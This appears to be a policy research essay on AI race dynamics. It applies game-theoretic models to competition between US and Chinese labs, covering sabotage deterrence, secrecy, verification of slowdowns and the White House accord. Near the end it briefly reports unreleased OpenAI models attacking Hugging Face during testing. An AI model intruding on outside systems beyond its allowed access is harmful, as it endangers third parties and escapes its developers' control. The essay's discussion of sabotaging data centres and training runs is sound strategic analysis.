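The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1978 why a follower might feel threatened by a leader that means no harm. In the *security dilemma* he described, many of the steps a state takes to protect itself also make other states less safe. Those states respond by arming, and everyone can end up worse off, even if nobody wanted to attack.

Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Frontier AI clearly meets the second condition. A model that finds flaws in software can help repair or exploit them, and an observer who sees only the data centre can't tell which its owner intends. Whether AI makes attacking easier is less clear, and Ding doubts that it will help hackers more than defenders.

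The leader's best policy depends on why the follower is competing. Jervis pointed out that threats can deter a state that wants to expand but will make a frightened state arm faster. Concessions can calm the frightened state but may encourage the expansionist one. The follower's behaviour may look much the same in both cases, so the leader may guess wrong and make matters worse.

The September 2026 debate about an AI slowdown shows how differently the US and China can see the same proposal. Amodei asked AI companies to slow down for safety, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, replied that the US would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Americans saw these as opposing camps, but the Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed thought both camps wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance.

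Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead will "want everyone else to slow down", but predicted that no company really would. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a cover for companies whose huge investments hadn't yet given them an overwhelming advantage. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open development that includes everyone. In the remarks Qi reports, Guo neither offered to slow down nor refused to.

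A state-run newspaper is better evidence of what the Chinese government wants people to hear than of what it believes, and Qi quoted no AI developers or military planners. But readers with no propaganda motive could reach the same conclusion, because Amodei's proposal also included tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. He combined these with a slowdown because the controls would protect the lead that made slowing down feasible, but from China the combination looks like a request to stay behind.

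Anthropic hopes that a large lead would help in safety talks, but Ding expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation, especially if checking compliance with an agreement comes to depend on devices built into the chips. He allows that the controls might still be justified, but thinks Anthropic should acknowledge the harm to cooperation.

### Sabotage and force

A follower that can't catch up may try to stop the leader instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that this threat could deter states from trying to dominate one another. If one state seemed about to build superintelligence, its rivals would try to prevent it, because they would expect either to fall under its power or to suffer when it lost control of the system. They could begin by spying, then secretly disrupt the training of models, and finally attack data centres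 or their power supplies. The three called this form of deterrence *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

If the leader's system could cause a catastrophe that harms both sides, the follower has a stronger motive to sabotage the leader than to race it. Launching an equally dangerous system first would only replace the leader's risk with its own, while stopping the leader would remove the risk, at least for a while. Suppose the follower thinks the leader's project has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, which it counts as a loss of 100, and will otherwise leave it at the leader's mercy, which it counts as a loss of 40. Its expected loss is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58. An attack with a 50% chance of stopping the project would reduce that loss by 29, so the follower should attack if it expects to lose less than 29 from retaliation.

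By this reasoning, pursuing a decisive lead provokes the attack. The follower has less to fear from a leader that promises to share its gains and can't use its AI to disarm others, so the follower's loss of 40 in the example would be smaller. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project has also described how the threat of destroying data centres could support cooperation between the US and China.

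Deterrence by sabotage faces serious objections. Nuclear deterrence works because a state can retaliate even after it has been attacked, whereas sabotage requires a state to act first, on a guess about what its rival will soon be able to do. AI improves gradually, and nobody has agreed which advance would justify an attack. A trailing state with poor intelligence about its rival might attack an ordinary commercial project, or not notice a dangerous one until it was too late.

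Sabotage might also achieve little. A developer can spread its work over many sites and keep copies of its models, so an attack may gain the follower only a few months. Bombing an American data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, which makes the threat hard to believe. Secret sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it is a poor deterrent if the leader mistakes it for an accident.

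The best-known historical cases mostly involved a stronger state attacking a weaker one's project, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. They are weak evidence about whether China would attack a nuclear-armed leader, but they do suggest that the US might sabotage a Chinese project that was catching up. That risk would give China a reason to hide its most advanced work.

The threat of sabotage also complicates the advice to secure a lead before extending it. The measures that prevent theft also make sabotage harder, so a follower that expects them to end its chance of stopping the leader has a reason to act before they are in place.

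## Does the answer change when there are more than two competitors?

When two rivals compare themselves only with each other, everything that one gains counts against the other. A third competitor gives them a reason to cooperate, because two rivals that make a good deal both move ahead of the one outside it. Snidal found that concern about relative gains is a much smaller obstacle to cooperation in this situation.

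In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, mutual restraint between two developers holds only if r, the weight each puts on relative gains, is at most 0.25. If the same two developers are among five equals, and each compares itself with the average of the other four, the partner's payoff carries a weight of only r/4. Mutual restraint is then worth 4 − 4(r/4) = 4 − r, while rushing against a restrained partner is still worth 3, so a deal between the two holds for any r below 1.

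With more rivals, each developer also needs less trust in its partner. At an r of 0.2, it has to be 92% sure that a sole rival will hold back, but only 72% sure that its partner will if that partner is one of four rivals.

AI doesn't have five equal competitors, though, and the US worries far more about China than about anyone else. If a developer directs 80% of its concern at one rival, a deal with that rival holds only up to an r of about 0.31, barely higher than the limit with just two competitors. Snidal accepted that relative gains could still shape cooperation where a few states matter most.

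Political scientists also dispute whether the result holds for *public goods*, which benefit everyone, including those who did not contribute. Partners in a trade deal can keep its gains to themselves, but a lower risk of catastrophe benefits all five developers. Suppose all five must hold back to avoid the danger, and a single developer that rushes gets 3 and leaves the others with 0. If all five hold back, each gets 4, and its rivals also average 4. Restraint is therefore worth 4 − 4r, as it was with two developers, and the limit for r is again 0.25.

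On these assumptions, extra competitors don't dilute anything, and each developer has to trust more rivals. Even a developer with an r of 0 has to be 67% sure that all the others will hold back. If each of four rivals is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the rest, the chance that all four will is 66%, just below that threshold.

### Do more competitors make a race more dangerous?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding competitors usually raises the risk of disaster. When the teams know each other's capabilities, which are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average risk at an enmity of 1 rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. At an enmity of 0.5, it rises from 42% to 67%. The leader's safety depends on its lead over the nearest follower, and the average lead shrinks from 0.33 with two teams to 0.17 with five. A team that is far behind the others adds no danger,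 because the leader can ignore it.

Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting precautions. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others. With capabilities ranging up to 6 instead of 1, and an enmity of 0.5, their formula gives a risk of 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

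Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that two is the worst number of competitors. Each player in the model develops its own version of a risky technology and decides how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make a version more powerful and more likely to win, but the least restricted version determines the risk for everyone. Suppose each player values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and making its version 1% more powerful improves its odds by about 3%. In the safest equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is then about 7% with two players and 5% with five. It is lower with more players because loosening restrictions slightly is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe is just as bad for the player that causes it. There is also always a worse equilibrium, in which nobody restricts anything.

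This offers limited reassurance because the player keenest to win sets the level of risk for everyone. If a third player joins the first two and values winning half as much as what it would lose, the risk rises from 7% to 22%. A newcomer to AI is quite likely to be keener to win than the established companies because it has less to lose.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a different conclusion from Polborn's earlier model. They model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Restricting a technology has no direct cost in the earlier model, but here safety and speed use the same scarce resources. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry devotes more of it to speed, which makes both an early arrival of AGI and a catastrophe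 more likely.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper on competition between AI companies, warned that companies might cut safety until winning was barely worth it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms can go past that point. When the number of firms exceeds a critical threshold, they all race, even though each expects that reaching AGI would harm the firm more than help it.

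In an invented example, AGI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster that costs a firm 100, and otherwise earns the winner 50. A firm on its own would expect to lose 10 by building it (0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100), so it wouldn't. But if four rivals are going to race anyway, the firm faces the 40% risk whether or not it joins. Joining gives it a one-in-five chance of winning, which is worth 0.2 × 0.6 × 50 = 6, so it joins. Dziuda gives much the same explanation in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's three authors work.

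The critical number of firms also matters for a lead in compute. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can still lower the risk when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above the critical number it raises the risk. A national policy of building as many data centres as possible could therefore make AI safer if the industry has two or three labs and more dangerous if it has many.

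These models leave out some ways competition can encourage caution. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), *AI Safety and Competition*, firms may rush to be first, but they may also hold back so that rivals make the early mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that firms spend more on safety when they compete on it, though competition also reduces the profits that pay for it. Competition on safety could matter a lot for faults that customers notice, but it would do less to prevent a catastrophe that nobody has yet experienced.

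### What makes three labs hurry?

Gan models three equally matched labs during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its compute on safety research, a fixed share of its choosing on making its models more capable, and the rest on serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab knows more when it reaches each level of capability. It also spends longer at each level, which adds danger, but in Gan's main scenario the extra knowledge reduces the danger by more.

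The labs finish this period in 18 months if they race and in 69 months under the shared rule that is best for them. That rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 6%, or to 4% if each lab also uses a quarter of its compute for safety.

To find out why the labs race, Gan asks how much an extra month would have to reduce the risk of the takeoff period before a lab would accept the delay. Gan measures this risk as *cumulative hazard*, roughly the sum of the monthly risks. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough, but a racing lab requires 8.3. Of those 8.3 points, 7.5 come from the contest for a commercial prize, 0.5 from the *hazard externality* (each lab counts only its own third of the danger it adds), and 0.25 from the lab's impatience.

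Gan then removes the contest and the externality separately.

| What makes the labs hurry, besides impatience | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The contest and the externality | 50% | 75% |
| The contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| The externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

The common rule removes 69 percentage points of risk. Ending the contest accounts for 63 of those points if it comes first, but only 27 if each lab already has to count all the danger it adds. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it adds behaves as if every reason it has to hurry, including the prize, were three times as strong.

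One lab can't reduce the risk much alone. If it cuts its capability research almost to nothing, as the common rule would require, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%. The risk is then 57%, so the lab has achieved about a quarter of the reduction the rule would, and has probably given up the prize.

Gan finds that the number of competitors affects whether rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down. With two equally matched labs, the rival always slows a little. With three, the others slow only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep without it, and with five, the threshold rises to 15 times. Otherwise they speed up. This suggests that setting an example works best in a small field. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, and expect rivals to slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to doing so itself.

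More labs also race harder.

| Number of labs | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Going from one lab to two adds far more risk than going from two to five. Gan and Polborn agree that having any rival matters more than the number of rivals. The table is also based on the assumption that an extra lab running at the same pace adds no danger by itself. If an extra lab does add danger, each lab may race less hard, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

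Gan assumed how fast labs race and took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project. The main scenario requires the labs to settle on spending half their compute on capability research, but no strength of contest leads them to do so if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The labs' payoffs also leave out revenue from customers along the way, so they greatly understate what delay would cost a real company. The 69 months are therefore a poor guide to how long a real rule should slow things down, though the way the two causes multiply doesn't depend on the exact figures.

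All the labs in Gan's scenarios start level, but the formulas can also be used to calculate the effect of a lead. When the three labs are level, gaining a month on both rivals raises a lab's payoff by 2.5%. The increase is 2.1% for a lab already a year ahead of both rivals and 1.3% for one two years ahead. So a lab's incentive to go faster shrinks as its lead grows, but only slowly. A lab that is a year ahead still has a 45% chance of losing the prize.

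### Whose lead is it?

A country can be far ahead of its foreign rival while its own companies are almost level. The country may then have a safety margin of several months that no single company has. Suppose three American labs are 12, 11 and 9 months ahead of the best Chinese one, and the first wants to stop for six months of safety work. It would still be six months ahead of China afterwards, but one American rival would have passed it after a month and the other after three. If all three stopped together, they would keep their order and all stay ahead of China.

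The model by Armstrong and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. The leader can be only as safe as its most threatening follower allows, and each follower's threat depends on how close it is and how much it would hate to lose. Suppose a leading American lab has a lead of 0.3 over a Chinese rival with an enmity of 0.6, and a lead of 0.05 over an American rival with an enmity of 0.2. The Chinese rival would allow the leader a safety level of 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, but the American rival allows only 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25. If the leader doubles its lead over the Chinese rival to 0.6, its safety level stays at 0.25.

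The biggest problem with treating each country as one player is that it ignores competition within the country. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, models a race between the US and China this way. That may be reasonable for studying sabotage or war, which governments control. It is misleading about safety work, because a company decides when to stop training a model, and its closest competitor may be in the same city.

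Export controls slow Chinese labs without giving any American lab an advantage over another. They might still help by taking a competitor out of the contest. If a Chinese lab counted as the fourth competitor in Gan's model, leaving it hopelessly behind would reduce the risk from 81% to 75%. That would help, but the American labs could reduce the risk much more by slowing down together.

Merging the American labs would turn the national lead into one organisation's lead. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation sometimes helps. In the example with two followers, a merger would raise the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.5. Even if the merger frightened the Chinese lab enough to raise its enmity to 1, safety would still be 0.3. But the merged organisation would hold enormous power, with no domestic competitor to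 expose its mistakes, and it would still have commercial reasons to take risks.

### Can the companies slow down together?

Several of the companies' leaders have said they would like to slow down if the others did. Bueno de Mesquita says in the UChicago Harris article that such calls may be partly self-interested, because a rule that binds everyone frees a firm from the pressure to cut safety to keep up. The companies' most prominent joint commitment so far contains no such rule.

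On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred term for AI. The accord asks each company for four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
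- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The commitments are voluntary, with no penalties for breaking them and no requirement to publish the audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text of the commitments says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering it.

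Gan objects that the accord doesn't limit speed, so each lab gains as much as before from going faster. Turning the four layers into law wouldn't change that. Better audits might lead labs to do more safety work, but the labs would use some of the improvement to speed up. If every lab raised the share of compute it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs would put the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall from 75% to 54%.

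That is still a useful reduction, slightly larger than a single lab achieves by almost stopping its capability research. The model also doesn't account for how well the auditors would do their job, and an auditor who stopped a dangerous release could do a lot of good. But the accord doesn't solve the problem of the three American labs in the example, each of which would lose its place by stopping alone.

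An agreement on speed would face an obstacle in American antitrust law that an agreement on audits mostly avoids, because a promise by rival companies to delay better products could look like a cartel. Even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, according to a law firm that Gan cites. The Department of Justice judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under the *rule of reason*, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Gan thinks the law could treat limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but admits that the model doesn't show such an exemption would be harmless.

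The government could avoid much of this difficulty by setting the limit itself, since the companies would then be obeying a law rather than making a private deal. If every American lab were under the same rule, the lead over China would then determine how long they could take. Gan's 69-month period is 51 months longer than the race, so it would use up more than four years of lead if China kept going at full speed. If the rule could delay the labs by no more than 12 months, it would at best lower the risk from 75% to 47%.

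## Does it help if competitors can see each other's progress?

A developer might want to know how capable a rival's systems are, how careful the rival is being, and whether it has slowed down. Studies of openness in technology races often seem to disagree because they cover different kinds of this information. Learning about a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous, while learning that a rival has slowed down usually makes it easier to stop, with one odd exception.

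### Knowing how capable a rival is

Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race in which chance sets each team's capability, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. They calculated the risk of disaster under three assumptions about what teams know. With *no information*, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With *private information*, each team knows only its own capability. With *public information*, every team knows all teams' capabilities. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

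| Capability range and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 3, enmity 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0 to 3, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information makes a race more dangerous, and that "we'd be better off not knowing". Their strongest evidence is that teams that know nothing settle on a safety level of 0.5 when capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1. If a team cut its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning would rise by one point, which adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to its expected benefit. But the extra danger in the half of cases it would have won anyway subtracts 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so the team gains nothing. Taking risks becomes more attractive if a team knows that it is weak and so has less to lose,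 or that its rival is close and so it has more to gain.

Secrecy can turn public information into private information, and the table shows that this may raise or lower the risk. It can't create the no-information case, because a developer still knows its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 came close to that case, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is much less true now.

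This is because strong teams that can't see their competitors' progress expect to win, so they can be careful. The winner then takes risks only if both teams are weak. When progress is public, the winner takes risks whenever the teams are close, even if both are strong. If capabilities range from 0 to 3 and enmity is 1, the winner takes risks 44% of the time with secrecy and 56% without it. If the range doubles, these figures fall to 11% and 31%. Secrecy therefore helps most when ability matters much more for winning than cutting corners does.

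*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. In the paper, a race is *decisive* if a small advantage in performance (capability minus safety) makes victory much more likely. In the main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when an advantage of 0.1 wins more than about 65% of the time. In less decisive races, it is safer.

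When competitors can see each other's progress, most of the danger comes from close rivals. They quickly become more careful as luck plays a larger part in the race, because a small cut in safety no longer decides who wins. When progress is private, much of the danger comes from weak competitors who take risks because they expect to be behind, and their behaviour changes more slowly as the role of luck grows.

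Emery-Xu and colleagues think races tend to become more decisive as research matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the US could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and was working fast and in secret. The same information about a rival could therefore be reassuring early in a race but dangerous near the end. It's hard to say where AI is now, because developers can partly predict what more compute will do for a model but not who will find the next important method.

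Emery-Xu and colleagues offer suggestive historical cases, but only one for each situation. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the US hurried to build its own missiles. In 1961, the US learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The researchers suggest that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented a dangerous race.

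Seeing Soviet progress might have helped, but the US had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of its build-up came after it learned that it was ahead. A competitor that knows it is ahead may still extend its lead.

The other cases show why a country might hide or display its progress. The Soviet Union openly launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The US then prioritised its own delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between the 1970s and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals.

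### Knowing how careful it is

Seeing a rival's precautions, as distinct from its capability, can help both sides. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a lead of 0.3 over a follower with an enmity of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.5, because the follower would undercut anything higher. If the follower binds itself to a safety level of at least 0.7, and the leader can verify this, the leader can take almost every precaution and still win. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to nearly 1, and the follower's from 0.2 to nearly 0.4.

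The follower's promise has to be binding, though, because once the leader is being careful, the follower could win by dropping its own precautions. A safety policy that the company can rewrite next month is not much use as a binding promise.

Sharing safety information can also reveal how capable a lab is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Haotian Ding, 2026) models a lab that has found evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish a warning. The warning helps others protect themselves. But advanced projects produce such findings more often, so a warning also suggests to a rival that the lab is ahead, and the rival may speed up to catch it. Advanced labs lose more when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

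In an invented example, 60% of dangerous findings come from advanced labs, and a rival will speed up only if it thinks the chance that the lab is advanced is at least 50%. A lab gains 3 from publishing and loses anything from 0 to 10. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses another 4 and a less advanced lab another 2. By Ding's formulas, advanced labs then publish 15% of their dangerous findings and the others publish 22.5%, and the rival speeds up after 37.5% of these warnings. If a government subsidy raises the gain from publishing to 4, advanced labs publish 20% and the others 30%, but the rival speeds up after half of the warnings.

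So paying for warnings would produce more warnings and more racing. Sending warnings confidentially to the people who can fix the problem reduces the pursuit by rivals that public warnings set off. Even without a confidential channel, a lab that publishes only to prevent an accident lowers the overall risk, because it would have kept quiet if it expected its rival's reaction to do more harm than the warning did good.

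Some evidence suggests that AI companies react to news of each other's progress. OpenAI says it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 changed OpenAI's release schedule.

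### Knowing whether it has stopped

In the models discussed so far, each competitor chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to the other's choice. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that information may play a different role where agreements are possible, because each side can make its restraint depend on the other's. Fudenberg and Koh study a similar situation in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, a firm that stops can never restart but keeps earning, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped.

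If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop no later than the point where the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. If one firm stops there, the other will see this and stop too, because it has no reason to go on alone. Each firm therefore knows that it can end the race by stopping, and prefers that to going on.

Suppose progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 50% a year, while the hazard rate starts at 0.1 a year and doubles every year. The firms stop after about 2.3 years, when the hazard rate reaches 0.5. A firm with no rival would stop at the same point, so competition adds no danger in this example if the firms can observe each other perfectly. But they have already run a 44% risk of disaster by the time they stop. Observing each other lets them avoid a race neither wants, but it doesn't make them value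 safety more than their profits require.

The argument also assumes that stopping is permanent. If a firm could restart, its rival couldn't treat a stop as final, and Fudenberg and Koh say the limit would no longer apply. Real pauses are usually temporary and hard to check. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. An announcement like that doesn't let a rival confirm that training has stopped or see when it restarts.

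In Fudenberg and Koh's next version, a firm takes time to notice that its rival has stopped. Until then, it keeps advancing, which takes profit from the firm that stopped and keeps both in danger. If the delay is long enough, each firm does better to keep racing as long as the other does. Both may then keep racing even though the race is certain to end in disaster, but they could also both stop.

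In the main example, if a unit of time is a year, a race lasts one year on average before disaster. If both firms stopped at once, each would get the equivalent of ten years of current profit, compared with only 1.2 years from racing forever. Racing forever is still an equilibrium if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that the other has stopped. That limit is very generous, but it depends on how patient the firms are. If they discounted future profits at 100% a year instead of 10%, the limit would be 18 months.

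When firms learn of each other's progress quickly enough, both eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still prefer the other to stop first, since whoever stops last finishes slightly ahead. But when the other firm will notice quickly, that advantage is too small to justify risking a disaster for long. The faster the firms notice, the less they overshoot the point where they would have stopped if they could observe each other perfectly.

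### When faster news makes things worse

The exception is when a firm fears that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival irrational, but a company that thought the danger was imaginary would behave the same way.

Two rational firms can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it notices. The next table shows the value of each choice in years of current profit, using Fudenberg and Koh's formulas and the same example. The calculation assumes that each firm believes there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational.

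| Average time to notice a stop | Keep to an agreed date | Wait to see the rival stop | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

If news of a rival's progress takes four years to arrive, firms stop on the agreed date. A firm could keep racing until it had proof that its rival had stopped, but it would probably spend years in danger before the proof arrived.

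If a firm takes one year to learn that its rival has stopped, it does better to wait for proof than to stop on the agreed date. The other firm reasons the same way, so neither stops on that date. Neither will stop first, because even a rational rival would take too long to follow.

If news takes three months to arrive, a firm does better by stopping first than by racing forever, because a rational rival would follow soon enough to make stopping worthwhile.

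The first change comes when the average time to notice falls to about 2.3 years, and the second when it falls to about seven months. Between those two points, every equilibrium ends in disaster. A government that improved its intelligence about a rival from poor to fair could therefore make impossible an agreement that would have held before.

However, this trap looks fairly narrow. In the example, it exists only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7% and 12%. If the danger were lower, so that a race lasted 20 months on average, the range would be about 34% to 42%. If firms trust each other more than that, at least one way of stopping works however fast the news travels. If they trust each other much less, no way of stopping works. In the original example, even instant detection isn't enough when the chance is below about 5%. Trust and observation are both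 necessary here, and more of one can't always make up for a lack of the other.

### Models that rivals can't see

Competitors can also learn of progress late because AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that pace together at the safety threshold but see each other's models only when they are deployed, after a fixed lag. Each firm will start racing if it sees that the other has cheated.

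A competitor that cheats can race until its rival notices. If working safely means advancing at half of full speed, and the rival takes six months to notice, the cheat gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. The rival can then race too, but it can't make up the lost time. A longer delay allows a larger hidden lead, which makes cheating more tempting.

The lag matters only when the hazard is between the model's two cutoffs, where the firms might either race or pace. In that range, if there is a limit on how high the hazard can rise, pacing lasts only when the lag is short enough.

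In another invented example, safety again advances at half of full speed. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 60% a year and its rival's progress lowers them at 40%. The firm discounts the future at 30% a year. These figures give cutoffs at hazard rates of 0.1 and 0.3 a year. Just above the lower cutoff, at 0.11, firms can keep pacing with a lag of up to three months. At 0.12 the limit is six months, and at 0.15 it is about 15 months. Observation matters most when the danger is barely enough to justify pacing, because pacing is then worth little more than racing and even a small hidden lead is tempting.

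The model assumes, too optimistically, that a system is harmless until its developer deploys it. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July were unreleased. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. A hidden system can therefore endanger others while giving its developer a lead.

### Can a leader keep its secrets and still slow down with its rivals?

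A leader that protects its lead through secrecy makes it harder for its rivals to slow down with it. If a rival can't see whether the leader has slowed, it has to consider that the leader may be racing in secret, which gives it more reason to race too. The leader expects this and so has less reason to slow down. In these models, the leader's restraint matters most for everyone's safety because the frontier creates most of the danger.

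Secrecy can therefore lengthen a lead while making it less useful for safety. A leader that needs only six months of work and has a nine-month lead can do the work alone and in private. One that needs several years will probably have to slow down together with its rivals, who will need to see what it is doing. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause would require "that each can verify that the others have actually stopped". According to Fortune, AI labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that can confirm a slowdown is happening.

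The security case for secrecy is strong, though. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. A rival that steals a finished model could gain much more than one that only learns the model exists. If the race is close and decisive, publishing exact capabilities could push both sides to cut corners even if nobody steals anything.

Some capabilities are also safer if few people have them for a while. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release of AI that can find flaws in software. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers and defenders both improve and neither gains much advantage, which the paper calls a Red Queen's race. If defenders get it first, they can repair flaws before attackers find them. The paper's numbers are rough because they rely on a panel of language models to estimate the models' abilities from benchmark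 results, without direct measurement. The reasoning is sound, and Anthropic followed it by giving Mythos Preview to selected organisations before launching a similar model for general use.

But these are mostly reasons to hide a model's weights, the methods behind it and the flaws it has found. A rival deciding whether to slow down needs other facts, such as whether a large training run has stopped or how much compute a lab is using to make its models more capable. Fudenberg and Koh suggest putting an outside evaluator inside a lab to reveal internal progress. The evaluator could report those facts without publishing anything that would help a rival build the model. Total secrecy also rules out a pact like the one Stafford and Trager describe, which requires the leader to share some of its discoveries.

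The separation won't be perfect. When a lab is reported to have stopped at a certain point, its rivals learn roughly how far it got, and every extra person with access could leak information. These risks may be too great for a lab that is a few months ahead and badly protected. A lab with good security can let an evaluator in more safely, so protecting a model from theft can make it easier to be open about whether work on it has stopped.

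The follower's secrecy does similar damage. If China hid its most advanced work for fear of American sabotage, the US could have a year's lead without knowing that the lead was safe to use. Its secrecy would also keep China from showing that it had slowed down, even if it wanted to.

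## Is a verified agreement easier to reach from a large lead or from near parity?

If the safety work takes longer than any lead is likely to last, the US and China will have to slow down together, and each will want proof that the other has done so. Anthropic thinks the US should negotiate from a big lead. But China may never sign an agreement that keeps it far behind.

### Negotiating from strength

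Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the prospects for productive talks with China "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It also called a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for democracies to get favourable terms from authoritarian states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the US to seek coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

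The US could use better chips, access to American models or help with safety methods as leverage, offering them to China and withholding them if it refused to cooperate. Chips are the most valuable of these, but Amodei doesn't want to trade them because the controls on them protect the lead. Without chips, the main thing the US can offer is to slow down itself. Chips may also be worth less to China than they seem. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy under licence. He still thought China's own chips were "probably many years behind".

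A large lead also lets the leader safely make more concessions, including accepting weaker checks. Suppose both sides stop, the follower cheats, and inspectors take six months to notice. A leader that was twelve months ahead is still six months ahead. This seems to be the best argument for negotiating with a large lead, because strict checks are hard to agree on. The lead doesn't reassure the follower, though. If the leader cheats for six months, a follower that was twelve months behind is now eighteen months behind and may never catch up.

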